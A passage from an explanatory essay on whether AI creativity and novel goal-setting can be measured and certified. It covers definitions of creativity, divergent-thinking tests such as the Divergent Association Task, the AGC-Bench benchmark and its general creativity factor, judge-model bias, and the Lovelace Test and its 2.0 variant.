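# Whether creativity and novel goal-setting can be measured and certified in AI systems

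## What creativity, goal-setting and certification mean

Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask whether tests can show that a system is creative, meaning that it can produce work that is both new and worthwhile, and whether they can show that it sets goals nobody gave it. The question usually comes up over a particular result. In May 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that many mathematicians considered it the most significant piece of AI mathematics up to then. A week later, human researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture. The result was new and worthwhile by any ordinary standard. Whether it shows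 that the system has an ability to produce such results depends on what the word "creative" covers and on how far one success supports a prediction about the next.

### Definitions of creativity

People describe persons, processes and products as creative, and most definitions begin with the product, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The standard definition in psychology, as Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger stated it in 2012, requires both originality and effectiveness. Originality, which most AI papers call novelty, means departure from earlier work. Effectiveness, or usefulness, means worth by the standards of the field, so a proof has to be correct and a bridge has to stand. Requiring both excludes a random string of letters, which is almost certainly new but is the kind of thing Immanuel Kant called "original nonsense", as well as a reinvented wheel,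 which works but is not new.

That both conditions are necessary matters as soon as anyone turns the definition into a number. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, point out that if one adds the two scores, an aeroplane made of cinder blocks does rather well, because its originality makes up for its uselessness. Multiplication closes that loophole, since a zero on either side gives zero, but it drags down the middle of the scale: a product with 0.5 on both counts comes out at 0.25. Their remedy is a weighted geometric mean,

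C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1,

where U is utility and O is originality, each between 0 and 1. With equal weights, 0.5 and 0.5 now give 0.5, and a zero still vetoes the whole. The weights do a good deal of work, however. Take a solid but familiar design (U = 0.9, O = 0.3) and a strange, half-working one (U = 0.4, O = 0.8). Equal weights put the strange one ahead, 0.57 to 0.52. If utility gets a weight of 0.7, which Kim and Runco suggest might suit an East Asian setting, the familiar one wins by 0.65 to 0.49. The formula fixes how to combine two judgements and leaves open who makes them.

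Philosophers have disputed the value condition. A torturer may devise an ingenious new instrument, and it seems odd to deny that it is creative just because it is evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Berys Gaut's answer that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further and hold that a torture device may be creative even if it fails at torture. Gaut's reading is easier to build a test around, because it ties value to a purpose that an examiner can write down.

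Margaret Boden, the philosopher and cognitive scientist whose vocabulary much of this literature borrows, adds surprise as a third condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or physical objects that are new, surprising and valuable. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) noted in *Creativity in AI* that these conditions resemble those of the United States Patent Office, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. Boden treats creativity as a matter of degree, so the sensible question about an idea is how creative it is and in which way.

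Some theorists also require that the producer intended the work. When Kim and Runco add intentionality to their formula, they set it at zero for anything a machine made without a human collaborator. This makes the total score zero, however novel or effective the product is. Because the zero follows from their definition, no test of the system could change it.

"New" also needs qualifying. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image four centuries earlier, but the girl's remark is still truly imaginative unless an adult had fed her the parts of it. Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also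 P-creative, but not every P-creative idea is H-creative. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) applies both terms to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) defines them formally so that they differ only in the reference set, the earlier work with which one compares the new object. For P-creativity, a person's reference set is roughly what she has read, heard and thought. If a model's training data cover much of the public web, its reference set may already contain the answer.

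Boden also sorts creative work by how it comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity stays inside an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules already allowed. English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens put seven before "sinner" to describe Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, proposed that benzene is a ring, and opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

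Boden conceded in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since any change of rule, however trivial, allows something the old rules excluded. Somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental, and such judgements are now used in measuring AI. For *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), three trained annotators rated 300 episodes of machine-learning engineering on a five-point scale from routine (0) to transformational (4). They judged relative change, not novelty against the wider research literature, so they did not need deep expertise in every subfield. A high score on this scale is therefore evidence of P-creativity only.

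### Three things called goal-setting

Goal invention means forming an objective that nobody set in advance, which differs from inferring someone's goal or choosing among known goals. Suppose a woman goes abroad for the summer and leaves a neighbour in charge of her garden. She has said nothing about the tomatoes, but he sees new stakes and a full watering can beside them and concludes that she wants the plants to live. This is goal inference, because he works out an objective she already has. He then finds a list of three jobs (mow the lawn, paint the fence, clear the pond), has time for one, and paints the fence. He is choosing among known goals, perhaps with excellent judgement. In August he notices that one tomato plant ripens in deep shade, and he starts saving its seed to breed a variety for sunless gardens. This is goal invention, because nobody had that objective before he did.

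A passer-by who sees him saving seed cannot tell which of these is happening, because the owner might have hoped for such a tomato or put it on her list. An invented goal can also serve an older one, as it does if he breeds the tomato partly to please the owner. Most human goals are probably like that, so a definition that excluded them would count hardly any human goals as invented.

The unit distance conjecture dates from 1946, so the system that refuted it was working on a problem that people had posed. Physics World argues that posing problems requires a broader set of skills than solving them. In Fortune's (2026) coverage of an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard similarly said that understanding is fundamentally knowing what to ask. Even Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said after a later series of results that the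 company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics, The Algorithmic Bridge reported.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) connect this to psychological research in which people worked more creatively on problems they had discovered than on problems they were given. They hold that current AI agents (language models that plan, use tools and act in a loop) lack motivation of their own and work only on external inputs. In practice, it is easy to overlook where a goal originates. If a user asks a model to draft ten research questions, all ten may be new, but the goal of producing them came from the user. Experimental systems called autotelic agents generate their own training goals, but a programmer decided that they should.

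### From an output to a certificate

Boden defined creativity as an ability, so one output is not enough to establish it. Gaut gives the example of a person who walks through a studio and accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person has shown no talent. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) defend the view that AI can be creative without conscious intentions, but they agree that a machine that made one painting and then broke down would not count as creative. They require evidence that the system is organised in a way that could produce the same sort of work again. They look above all for repeated success, but they also count variation that is neither formulaic nor random, an intention stated beforehand, a good explanation afterwards, knowledge that somebody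 designed the system for such work, and signs that it adapts when it meets an obstacle. No single kind of evidence is strictly necessary.

Recording an output means stating that a certain system produced it on a certain date. Even an accurate record can have no predictive value. Measuring a capacity means estimating what the system can do in general, from a sample of tasks it could have failed. A February 2026 challenge called First Proof came closer to such a measurement. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that entrants had a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to have appeared in the training data, and that the models solved more than half. First Proof's questions were set in advance, so the unsolved ones are known, whereas the unit distance result came without a list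 of the problems the same system had failed to solve.

Ten questions is a small sample. A system that solves 40 per cent of such questions on average would get six or more out of ten right about one time in six. The entrants also gave their models varying amounts of human help, so some of the credit may belong to people.

A certificate is a warranted statement about how a system will behave beyond the cases tested, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. A driving examiner, for example, watches for perhaps forty minutes, but the licence covers years of driving on roads the examiner never saw. That is reasonable if the test roads resemble the others and the driver stays much the same. An AI system may not stay the same, because developers replace models often and change the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

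### Proxies and construct validity

Nobody can measure a capacity directly, as they can a person's height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to what language models can do. Testers therefore measure a proxy, which stands in for the capacity they care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

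In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark had construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics contest that bars calculators. Its questions are an unrepresentative sample of mathematics problems because the setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will cope with large numbers.

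Two checks on validity go back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on tests of the same construct should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should do so more strongly than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). A creativity test that correlated as strongly with general knowledge as with other creativity tests would fail the second check. A test that passes both checks among people may still not be valid for machines. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the list by the average distance between the words in a numerical map of meanings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple greedy algorithm working directly on those distances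 scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models, though few would call the algorithm creative. People have no table of word distances to consult, so their scores may still reflect something about how they think, but the test needs to be validated separately for machines.

### Five positions

There are at least five competing positions on whether any test of an AI system's outputs can justify a certificate. Some researchers hold that psychologists' tests of human creativity, once revalidated, can measure creativity in machines. Others favour a single test with a pass mark, such as the Turing-style test in *Human Creativity and AI* (2025), in which observers have reason to believe a system is creative if its work fools them. Others would measure how fast a system adapts to tasks unlike any it has met. Defenders of the process view want to examine how the system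 produced its work, since luck or copying can yield the same output as creativity. Sceptics argue that no finite set of tests can justify a claim about work whose nature nobody can specify in advance.

Much of the disagreement about creativity is over whether anyone can measure novelty, which depends on what the work is compared with, and whether anyone can judge the value of new work before the field has had time to use it. The disagreement about goal-setting is over whether an observer can distinguish a goal that a system invented from one that it inferred or chose from a list.

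## The case for measuring creativity with psychological tests

Psychologists have measured creativity in people since the middle of the twentieth century and know a good deal about the strengths and limits of their tests. Supporters of psychological testing argue that AI researchers should borrow these tests. A language model can take many of them with the same wording as a person, and a program can score both sets of answers by the same rule. This puts people and machines on one scale, with thousands of human scores to show what counts as high. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, chose a word task for this reason, without assuming that models arrive at their answers the way people do.

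Psychologists also have statistical methods for testing whether someone who does well on one creative task will do well on others. This matters for certification because claims about untested tasks are justified only if performance carries over to them.

### Two tests of divergent thinking

Most tests that researchers have given to models measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. Convergent thinking is the ability to find the one best answer.

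In the Alternate Uses Task, which dates from the 1960s, people list as many uses as possible for an everyday object. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) gave students two minutes per object to list uses for a brick, a paper clip, a newspaper, an ice tray and a rubber band. Two raters counted the distinct uses (fluency) and the categories they fell into (flexibility), and awarded points for rarity (originality). Tying up hair with the rubber band earned no points because more than 10 per cent of the sample had thought of it. Using it as string earned one point, as a tourniquet two, and as dental floss three, the score for uses that fewer than 1 per cent of the sample listed.

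When a test scores originality by how rare an answer is, a student's score depends on who else took the test and when. Using a paper clip to open a smartphone's card slot was once a rare answer and is now among the most common. Pooling people with AI models makes the problem worse, because a thousand runs of one model can make its most frequent answer common and lower the score of everyone else who gives it.

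Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to avoid the problem. Of the ten unrelated nouns that a person names, the scoring program keeps the first seven valid ones. It looks up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears across billions of web pages. Words that turn up in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. For n words with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the score is

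D = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)),

where the sum runs over every pair of words. In other words, the program takes the distance between the words of each pair, averages the distances and multiplies by 100. Seven words make 21 pairs.

A three-word example shows how the scoring works. The distances, multiplied by 100, are 81 between "bag" and "office", 79 between "office" and "shoes", and only 50 between "bag" and "shoes", which are often sold in the same shops and mentioned in the same sentences. The average is 70. Replacing "bag" and "shoes" with "bee" and "feast" changes the distances to 77, 90 and 92 and raises the average to 86. People's scores on the full test mostly lie between 65 and 90 and almost never exceed 100.

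There is decent evidence that the test measures something about people. Students who took it twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (a correlation of 0.73). Among 141 students, scores correlated at 0.32 with originality on the Alternate Uses Task, and at 0.50 among the 57 who had followed the instructions most closely. A correlation of 0.32 means that the two tests share only about a tenth of their variance, which is low for two measures of supposedly the same thing, but the established creativity tests correlated no better with each other. The *Frequently asked questions* page on the test's website describes the task as measuring "only a sliver" of creativity and adds that a comprehensive measure would also cover appropriateness and real-world achievement.

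### People and models on one scale

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, using Divergent Association scores from 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex. They collected 500 word lists from each of nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 and GeminiPro. GPT-4 beat the human average and GeminiPro equalled it. GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than GPT-4, although it was released later. The team then added models released up to June 2025. Several of these beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people.

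That last result is easy to overinterpret. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three in four people and still fall below it. GPT-4 nearly outscored that many. At its highest temperature, which makes its word choices more random, it averaged 85.6, above 72 per cent of people. The top half's scores also partly reflect luck, because they come from a single sitting. Given the retest correlation of 0.73, we would expect that group to lose about a quarter of its lead over the average on a second attempt.

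Repetition is a more serious problem for certification. "Microscope" appeared in 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's, while the most common word in human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent. The test scores each list separately, so a system that repeats one excellent list five hundred times still gets an excellent average. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reply that a model has no memory of its earlier runs, and that GPT-4 repeated itself less and scored higher at higher temperatures. Their reply is partly fair, but someone who buys a creative system presumably wants it to produce a variety of ideas.

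Other comparisons have come out differently. Chen and Ding (2023) found in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people when it always picked the most likely next word. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the findings on divergent thinking as contradictory and attributes this mainly to differences in method. The average human score also varies between studies. It was 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, a study of GPT-4, and 80.86 in the pooled sample of 26,585 people that Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. A model that scored 79 would therefore be above the human average in the first study but below it in the second.

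GPT-4 and its contemporaries are also an older generation. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, up to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, with 700 lists from each. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns. The fitted curve's coefficients imply that scores peak at roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then decline, though the sizes of the closed models are estimates. Scores depended more on which company built a model than on its size. In the simpler analysis, which adjusts for size, Mistral models scored about 12 points above Qwen models, almost twice the standard deviation among people. Differences in training probably explain a gap that wide, but it would take other evidence to show that the gap reflects a difference in creativity.

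### Random words and the conditional test

The main objection to the Divergent Association Task is that distance alone cannot separate creativity from noise. Schapiro and colleagues showed that a greedy algorithm that aims for a high score can beat both people and models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) instead generated 500 lists of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a dictionary database. None of the 15 models they tested beat the random lists at any temperature. They had replaced the original word vectors with newer ones because the old ones exaggerate the distance of rare words, but random nouns had also generally scored highest in Chen and Ding's earlier experiment.

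A defender of the test can answer that people have to suppress the associations that come to mind, and that their scores may reflect this effort. Models also follow the instruction. Every model in the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues scored higher when asked to name different words than when asked only to list ten. This shows that the models understood the task, but not that the task measures their creativity. Nakajima and colleagues also told models to maximise their Divergent Association score, and most then scored higher than under the ordinary instructions, so a model that already knows the test evidently has an advantage.

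To meet the objection, Nakajima and colleagues built a conditional version, published in January 2026. The model receives a cue word and has to name ten nouns that differ from each other as much as possible but are all associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. The program computes novelty exactly as before, and computes appropriateness as

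A = 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)),

averaged over the first seven valid words. A model has to pass a gate first: over 539 cues, its average appropriateness must exceed that of random nouns by a statistically significant margin. If it passes, its score is its average novelty.

All 15 models passed. The smaller and cheaper ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally scored highest, while the larger ones gave words that were closer to the cue and to each other. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that instruction and safety training push large models towards predictable answers, though they stress that their evidence is only correlational.

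The conditional test stops random lists from winning, but its relevance threshold is easy to pass. By the team's own calculation, about 11 answers would have been enough to tell even the weakest case from random nouns, and the models gave 539. Once a model passes, further relevance doesn't raise its score, so the final ranking still rewards distance, and a model can gain by straying from the cue. This rule is part of the reason small models rank as the most creative. The team's plots of novelty against appropriateness are more informative than the single score because they show a trade-off in which neither kind of model does best on both. The human reference point is based on only 11 annotators and 99 valid lists, and the ranking of models was stable across three kinds of word vector but did not hold with a fourth.

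Tests that grade relevance more strictly tend to favour stronger models. In *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), a model scores well if it finds many chains of association between concepts, provided the chains are close and different from one another. The strongest models did best, although models that reason at length before answering did not always beat those that do not. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) measured convergent performance and divergent exploration separately and found that only convergent performance improves with scale. If so, tests may need to report two scores for a model's creativity.

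### AGC-Bench and the general creativity factor

Psychologists rarely rely on one short task, and their best case rests on a large battery of tests. In July 2026, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues published the largest so far, *AGC-Bench*. They screened 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025, using language models for the first pass and graduate students for the next, and identified 497 distinct benchmarks. They got 78 datasets running in common software and tested 83 models on the 67 that were usable for text models. The datasets cover brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, storytelling, figurative language and humour. In one item, the model has to free a misaligned metal desk drawer using objects including pyjamas, a paint roller and an ice cube tray.

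Each dataset kept its original scoring rule. A model's overall score is its average position relative to the other models, in standard deviations, across all 67 datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but no model led in every domain.

For 24 of the scoring tasks, language models do the marking, and some judge models are more generous than others. A lenient examiner raises the marks of whoever lands on that examiner's pile. Beaty and colleagues therefore used three judge models, sent every answer to two of them, and fitted a statistical model in which

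P(judge r gives answer p more than k points) = σ(αᵣ(θₚ − βᵣₖ)).

Here θₚ is the quality of the answer, βᵣₖ is the quality at which judge r has an even chance of scoring an answer above k points, and αᵣ is how sharply that judge distinguishes good answers from bad. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If an answer is of average quality (θ = 0) and α is 1, a judge with a threshold of −0.9, about the typical severity of GPT-4.1 mini, scores it above k points 71 per cent of the time. A judge with a threshold of 0.04, like Gemini 3 Flash, does so 49 per cent of the time. Because the pairs of judges overlap, a computer can estimate the judges' severity together with the quality of the answers and correct for differences in severity. The correction made little difference to the ranking, which correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a single uncorrected judge.

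The main result comes from factor analysis. Imagine a table of every pupil's marks in six school subjects. If the pupils who do well in history also do well in chemistry and music, a single number per pupil is enough to reconstruct most of the table. Statisticians call whatever that number represents a factor. A single number would not be enough if marks in different subjects were unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman arrived at "g", or general intelligence, from a pattern of correlated marks like this one.

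Beaty and colleagues made a table of 83 models' scores in six creative domains. They rescaled each domain's scores to a variance of 1, giving a total variance of 6. One factor, which they call C, accounts for 4.89 of that total, or 81.5 per cent, and no other accounts for more than 0.47. In random tables of the same size, the first factor seldom exceeds 1.53. A value of 4.89 corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.78 between any two domains, so a model that is good at metaphors is probably good at scientific ideas too.

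They also tried to show that their tests respond to creativity in particular. They told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective", and switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in a separate set of 10 models. Measured in standard deviations of the changes across models, the creative instruction raised scores by 1.40 and reasoning raised them by 0.34. Both experiments used a smaller set of five tasks, scored for novelty and diversity using embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that also underlie the distance tests. The results are limited evidence that the tests respond to creativity in particular, because an instruction to be creative encourages unusual answers, which this scoring rewards. Judge models rated 99.4 per cent of the answers valid, but a valid answer need not be useful. Because the instruction had such a large effect, any certificate based on these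 tasks would also have to state the wording of the prompt.

The same five tasks were used to compare models with people: alternate uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. After invalid entries were removed, 201 people and 80 models remained. Models were more consistent across tasks than people were (0.64 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect consistency). The best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. It is not surprising that a person scored highest, since there were two and a half times as many people as models. People made up about the same share of the top 30 as of all participants, so neither group has a clear lead at the top on these tasks.

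### A common ability or a common cause

Factor analysis shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. If children aged five to fifteen took tests of reading, arithmetic and long jump, their scores would show a large common factor because older children are better at all three. Similarly, the 83 models range from small to very large and appeared between 2024 and 2026, and the bigger and newer ones tend to be better at most things.

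Beaty and colleagues anticipated this. They statistically removed the influence of one reasoning test, in which models solve letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets, and the factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the remaining variance. But that test is a weaker control than others they had, as their own correlations with the overall AGC-Bench score show.

| Measure compared with the overall AGC-Bench score | Models | Rank correlation |
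|---|---|---|
| Index of coding ability | 69 | 0.78 |
| Index of general capability | 74 | 0.77 |
| Test of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 57 | 0.62 |
| The five creativity tasks shared with people | 80 | 0.56 |
| Letter puzzles | 82 | 0.55 |

AGC-Bench agrees better with a coding index than with the team's own second measure of creativity. A creativity test with discriminant validity should agree better with the other creativity measure. The fault may lie with the five tasks, which mostly reward novelty. The two instruments can rank the same system very differently. Among the 80 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 14th on one and last on the other, while the small Ministral 8B goes from 69th to 3rd. The obvious next step would be to control for general capability, instead of letter puzzles, and see how much of C is left.

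There is some evidence that such tests would measure a distinct creative ability in AI models. Models with higher AGC-Bench scores agreed more closely with human raters when rating 1,862 creative answers (a correlation of 0.66), and a correlation of 0.34 remained after controlling for reasoning and knowledge. However, recognising creative work is not the same as producing it.

Shared judges probably do not explain the factor, because it reappears, at 73.6 per cent, in the 40 datasets that are scored by a formula without any judge. However, many of those formulas check whether the output matches a reference answer or overlaps with a reference text. They reward the expected answer, so general competence would produce a similar common factor.

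Judges' biases are a bigger problem when people and machines compete. On a set of 718 short stories, human raters gave GPT-4 and human authors nearly the same average score, while a GPT judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. A scoring model that Beaty and colleagues trained on their severity-corrected ratings still scored GPT-4's stories 0.51 points higher. Correcting for severity cannot remove a preference that all the judges share, because the correction uses only their disagreements.

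Shared training data are harder to rule out. The models come from 22 providers, but they were trained on much of the same public text, and many of the benchmarks were online before that training. If the larger models retain more of this material, their scores will rise in all six domains at once. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research with language models, treats GPT-4's advantage over people on the classic tasks as an upper bound until someone repeats the tests with material newer than the models. The robustness checks in AGC-Bench cover reasoning, scoring method and the choice of models, but not whether test material appeared in the training data.

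The way the table was built may also make the factor look stronger than it is. Averaging 67 datasets into six columns cancels out much of what is particular to each dataset, and it would hide a split between divergent and convergent tasks if most domains contain both. In CreativityPrism, an earlier benchmark with nine tasks and 17 models, scores agreed more within domains than across them. On present evidence, C seems to be largely general capability, perhaps with a smaller component specific to creative work. A common creative ability would be much more plausible if a training experiment showed that teaching a model to write better jokes also improved its scientific ideas but left its coding unchanged.

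An examiner might not need to know why five domains predict the sixth. If they do, a short test could stand in for a long one. But the prediction holds only for models that resemble these 83 and tasks that resemble these 67. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks don't easily capture transformational creativity, the kind that changes the rules of a field. Their scores are also relative to the models in the sample, so they don't provide a fixed pass mark.

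The case for psychological tests most needs evidence on whether models' scores predict creative achievement. Zhuo and colleagues note that in people, divergent thinking scores predict creative accomplishments to some degree. But neither the comparison with 100,000 people nor AGC-Bench tests whether the models with high scores are the ones that produce results like the unit distance counterexample.

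## The case for a single pass-or-fail test

AGC-Bench ranks models against one another and has no fixed pass mark. Ada Lovelace described something close to one in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. If origination is what machines lack, one genuine case of it would be enough to pass, and an examiner would not need AGC-Bench's 67 datasets or its factor analysis.

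The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that proposed his own test of machine intelligence. He wrote that her lack of evidence that machines could originate anything did not prove that they never would. He answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He preferred the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could check it. Machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated hastily what they would do. He blamed the complaint on the false assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it.

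Surprise alone is too weak a standard, as an example in Turing's paper shows. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. Turing knew how the program worked, and few people would call its replies creative even though they baffled outsiders.

### The Lovelace Test

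In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci based a test on what a machine's designer knows. They thought Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, encourages programmers to trick the judge. They also rejected Turing's reply to Lovelace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because a machine can do things nobody intended, through a designer's carelessness or a rare hardware error, without originating anything.

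*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) sets out their three conditions. An artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

1. A produces an output, o.
2. A produced o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. H cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. Nor can anyone else who has H's knowledge and resources.

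The first condition sets no standard of quality. The second excludes accidents like the paint that spilled onto the canvas. The test depends almost entirely on the third condition. A program that writes limericks by filling in templates fails this condition because the designer can point to the template and the word list. The clause about other people with H's knowledge prevents a program from passing merely because its designer has forgotten how it works.

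The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people originate something almost every time they talk, since they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. If this counts as origination, Turing's test already tests for it through ordinary conversation. Chatbots now routinely produce such sentences, so a defender of the Lovelace Test has to mean something rarer. In the Mind Matters podcast transcript *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord asked for a remarkable artefact that nothing earlier anticipated, as he thinks nothing anticipated Proust's prose. Everyone who knows the system must also swear to having "no clue" how the machine made it.

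Whether any neural network could pass depends on what "explain" means. In a loose sense, its developers can explain everything it produces, because they chose the architecture and the data used to train it. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable because anyone able to build a system could explain its output given enough time, and for a learning system could deduce which data the output required. In a strict sense, the developers can explain hardly anything, because they cannot trace why a model with billions of parameters picked one adjective over another, so even a dull limerick would meet the third condition. Turing anticipated this difficulty when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it.

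*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) leans towards the strict sense. It treats generative models that learn without expert labels as closer to passing, and also requires that the system be able to claim the work as its own. This requirement would exclude little today, since a user can tell a chatbot to print such a claim.

In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord answers the black-box argument by saying that people understand the task even when they cannot follow the network. AlphaGo's celebrated and highly unconventional move against the Go champion Lee Sedol does not count for him, because perfect play in Go is definable and an algorithm for it exists, although it would take far too long to run. Nobody has an algorithm for writing a good novel, so a machine that wrote one would impress him if he could rule out pre-stored passages.

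This answer probably excludes too much. If a conjecture has a proof in a given formal system, a similar algorithm can find it by writing out every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof. This is certain to succeed, though far too slow to be practical. If such an algorithm disqualifies Go, it should disqualify theorem proving as well. Yet in 2022 Bringsjord named the frontiers of mathematics and logic among the fields in which he expected no machine to pass, so AI solutions of open problems, such as the unit distance counterexample, are obvious candidates for a pass. He could reply that he wants new axioms and concepts instead of proofs of existing conjectures. That would be consistent, but the result would then depend on how original the artefact is, and the designers' ignorance would matter much less.

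He also places creativity on a continuum, which fits awkwardly with a single pass mark. The lowest level is problem solving that surprises people. The next is what he calls MacGyver creativity, in which a machine takes an artefact that people made for one purpose and uses it for a completely different one. Genuine origination is far above both.

### Passes that depend on ignorance

Suppose a system passes the Lovelace Test in 2027, and in 2030 researchers learn to trace its outputs step by step. The system would no longer meet the third condition, because its designers could now explain the output, even though neither the system nor the output had changed. A company could protect its pass by studying its model less. We would not stop calling Proust creative if neuroscientists worked out how he composed his sentences.

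A defender can reply that the condition refers to what H knew at the time, so a later discovery does not undo an earlier pass. The wording allows this reading, but a pass then depends partly on what the designers knew in a particular year, whereas the holder of a certificate wants to know what the system will do next.

A better reply treats the third condition as a safeguard against cheating. Bringsjord introduced the designers' oath partly to exclude a hidden human who supplies the work. On this reading, a system passes only if nobody put the output into its code or training data. A good explanation of the network would then help an examiner instead of cancelling the pass. But the examiner would have to search everything the model had learned from. *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI*, a Mind Matters account of a conversation with the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras, calls this a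 monumental task.

Mappouras's second objection is that a designer who sets out to build a creative machine should not be surprised when it works. This seems weaker, because a designer may fully expect the machine to write good music and still be unable to explain how it arrived at a particular melody.

### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl's alternative gives the designer no role. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. The system passes if the evaluator judges that the result is of that type and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the field can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. In Riedl's example, the system has to write a love story in which aliens abduct the boy, and his girlfriend saves the world with help from a talking cat.

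The constraints are meant to prevent copying. An evaluator who chooses ten plot details, with twenty options for each, picks one of about ten trillion combinations, so the system is unlikely to have stored that particular story. This is the best feature of the proposal, because the evaluator does not have to inspect the training data.

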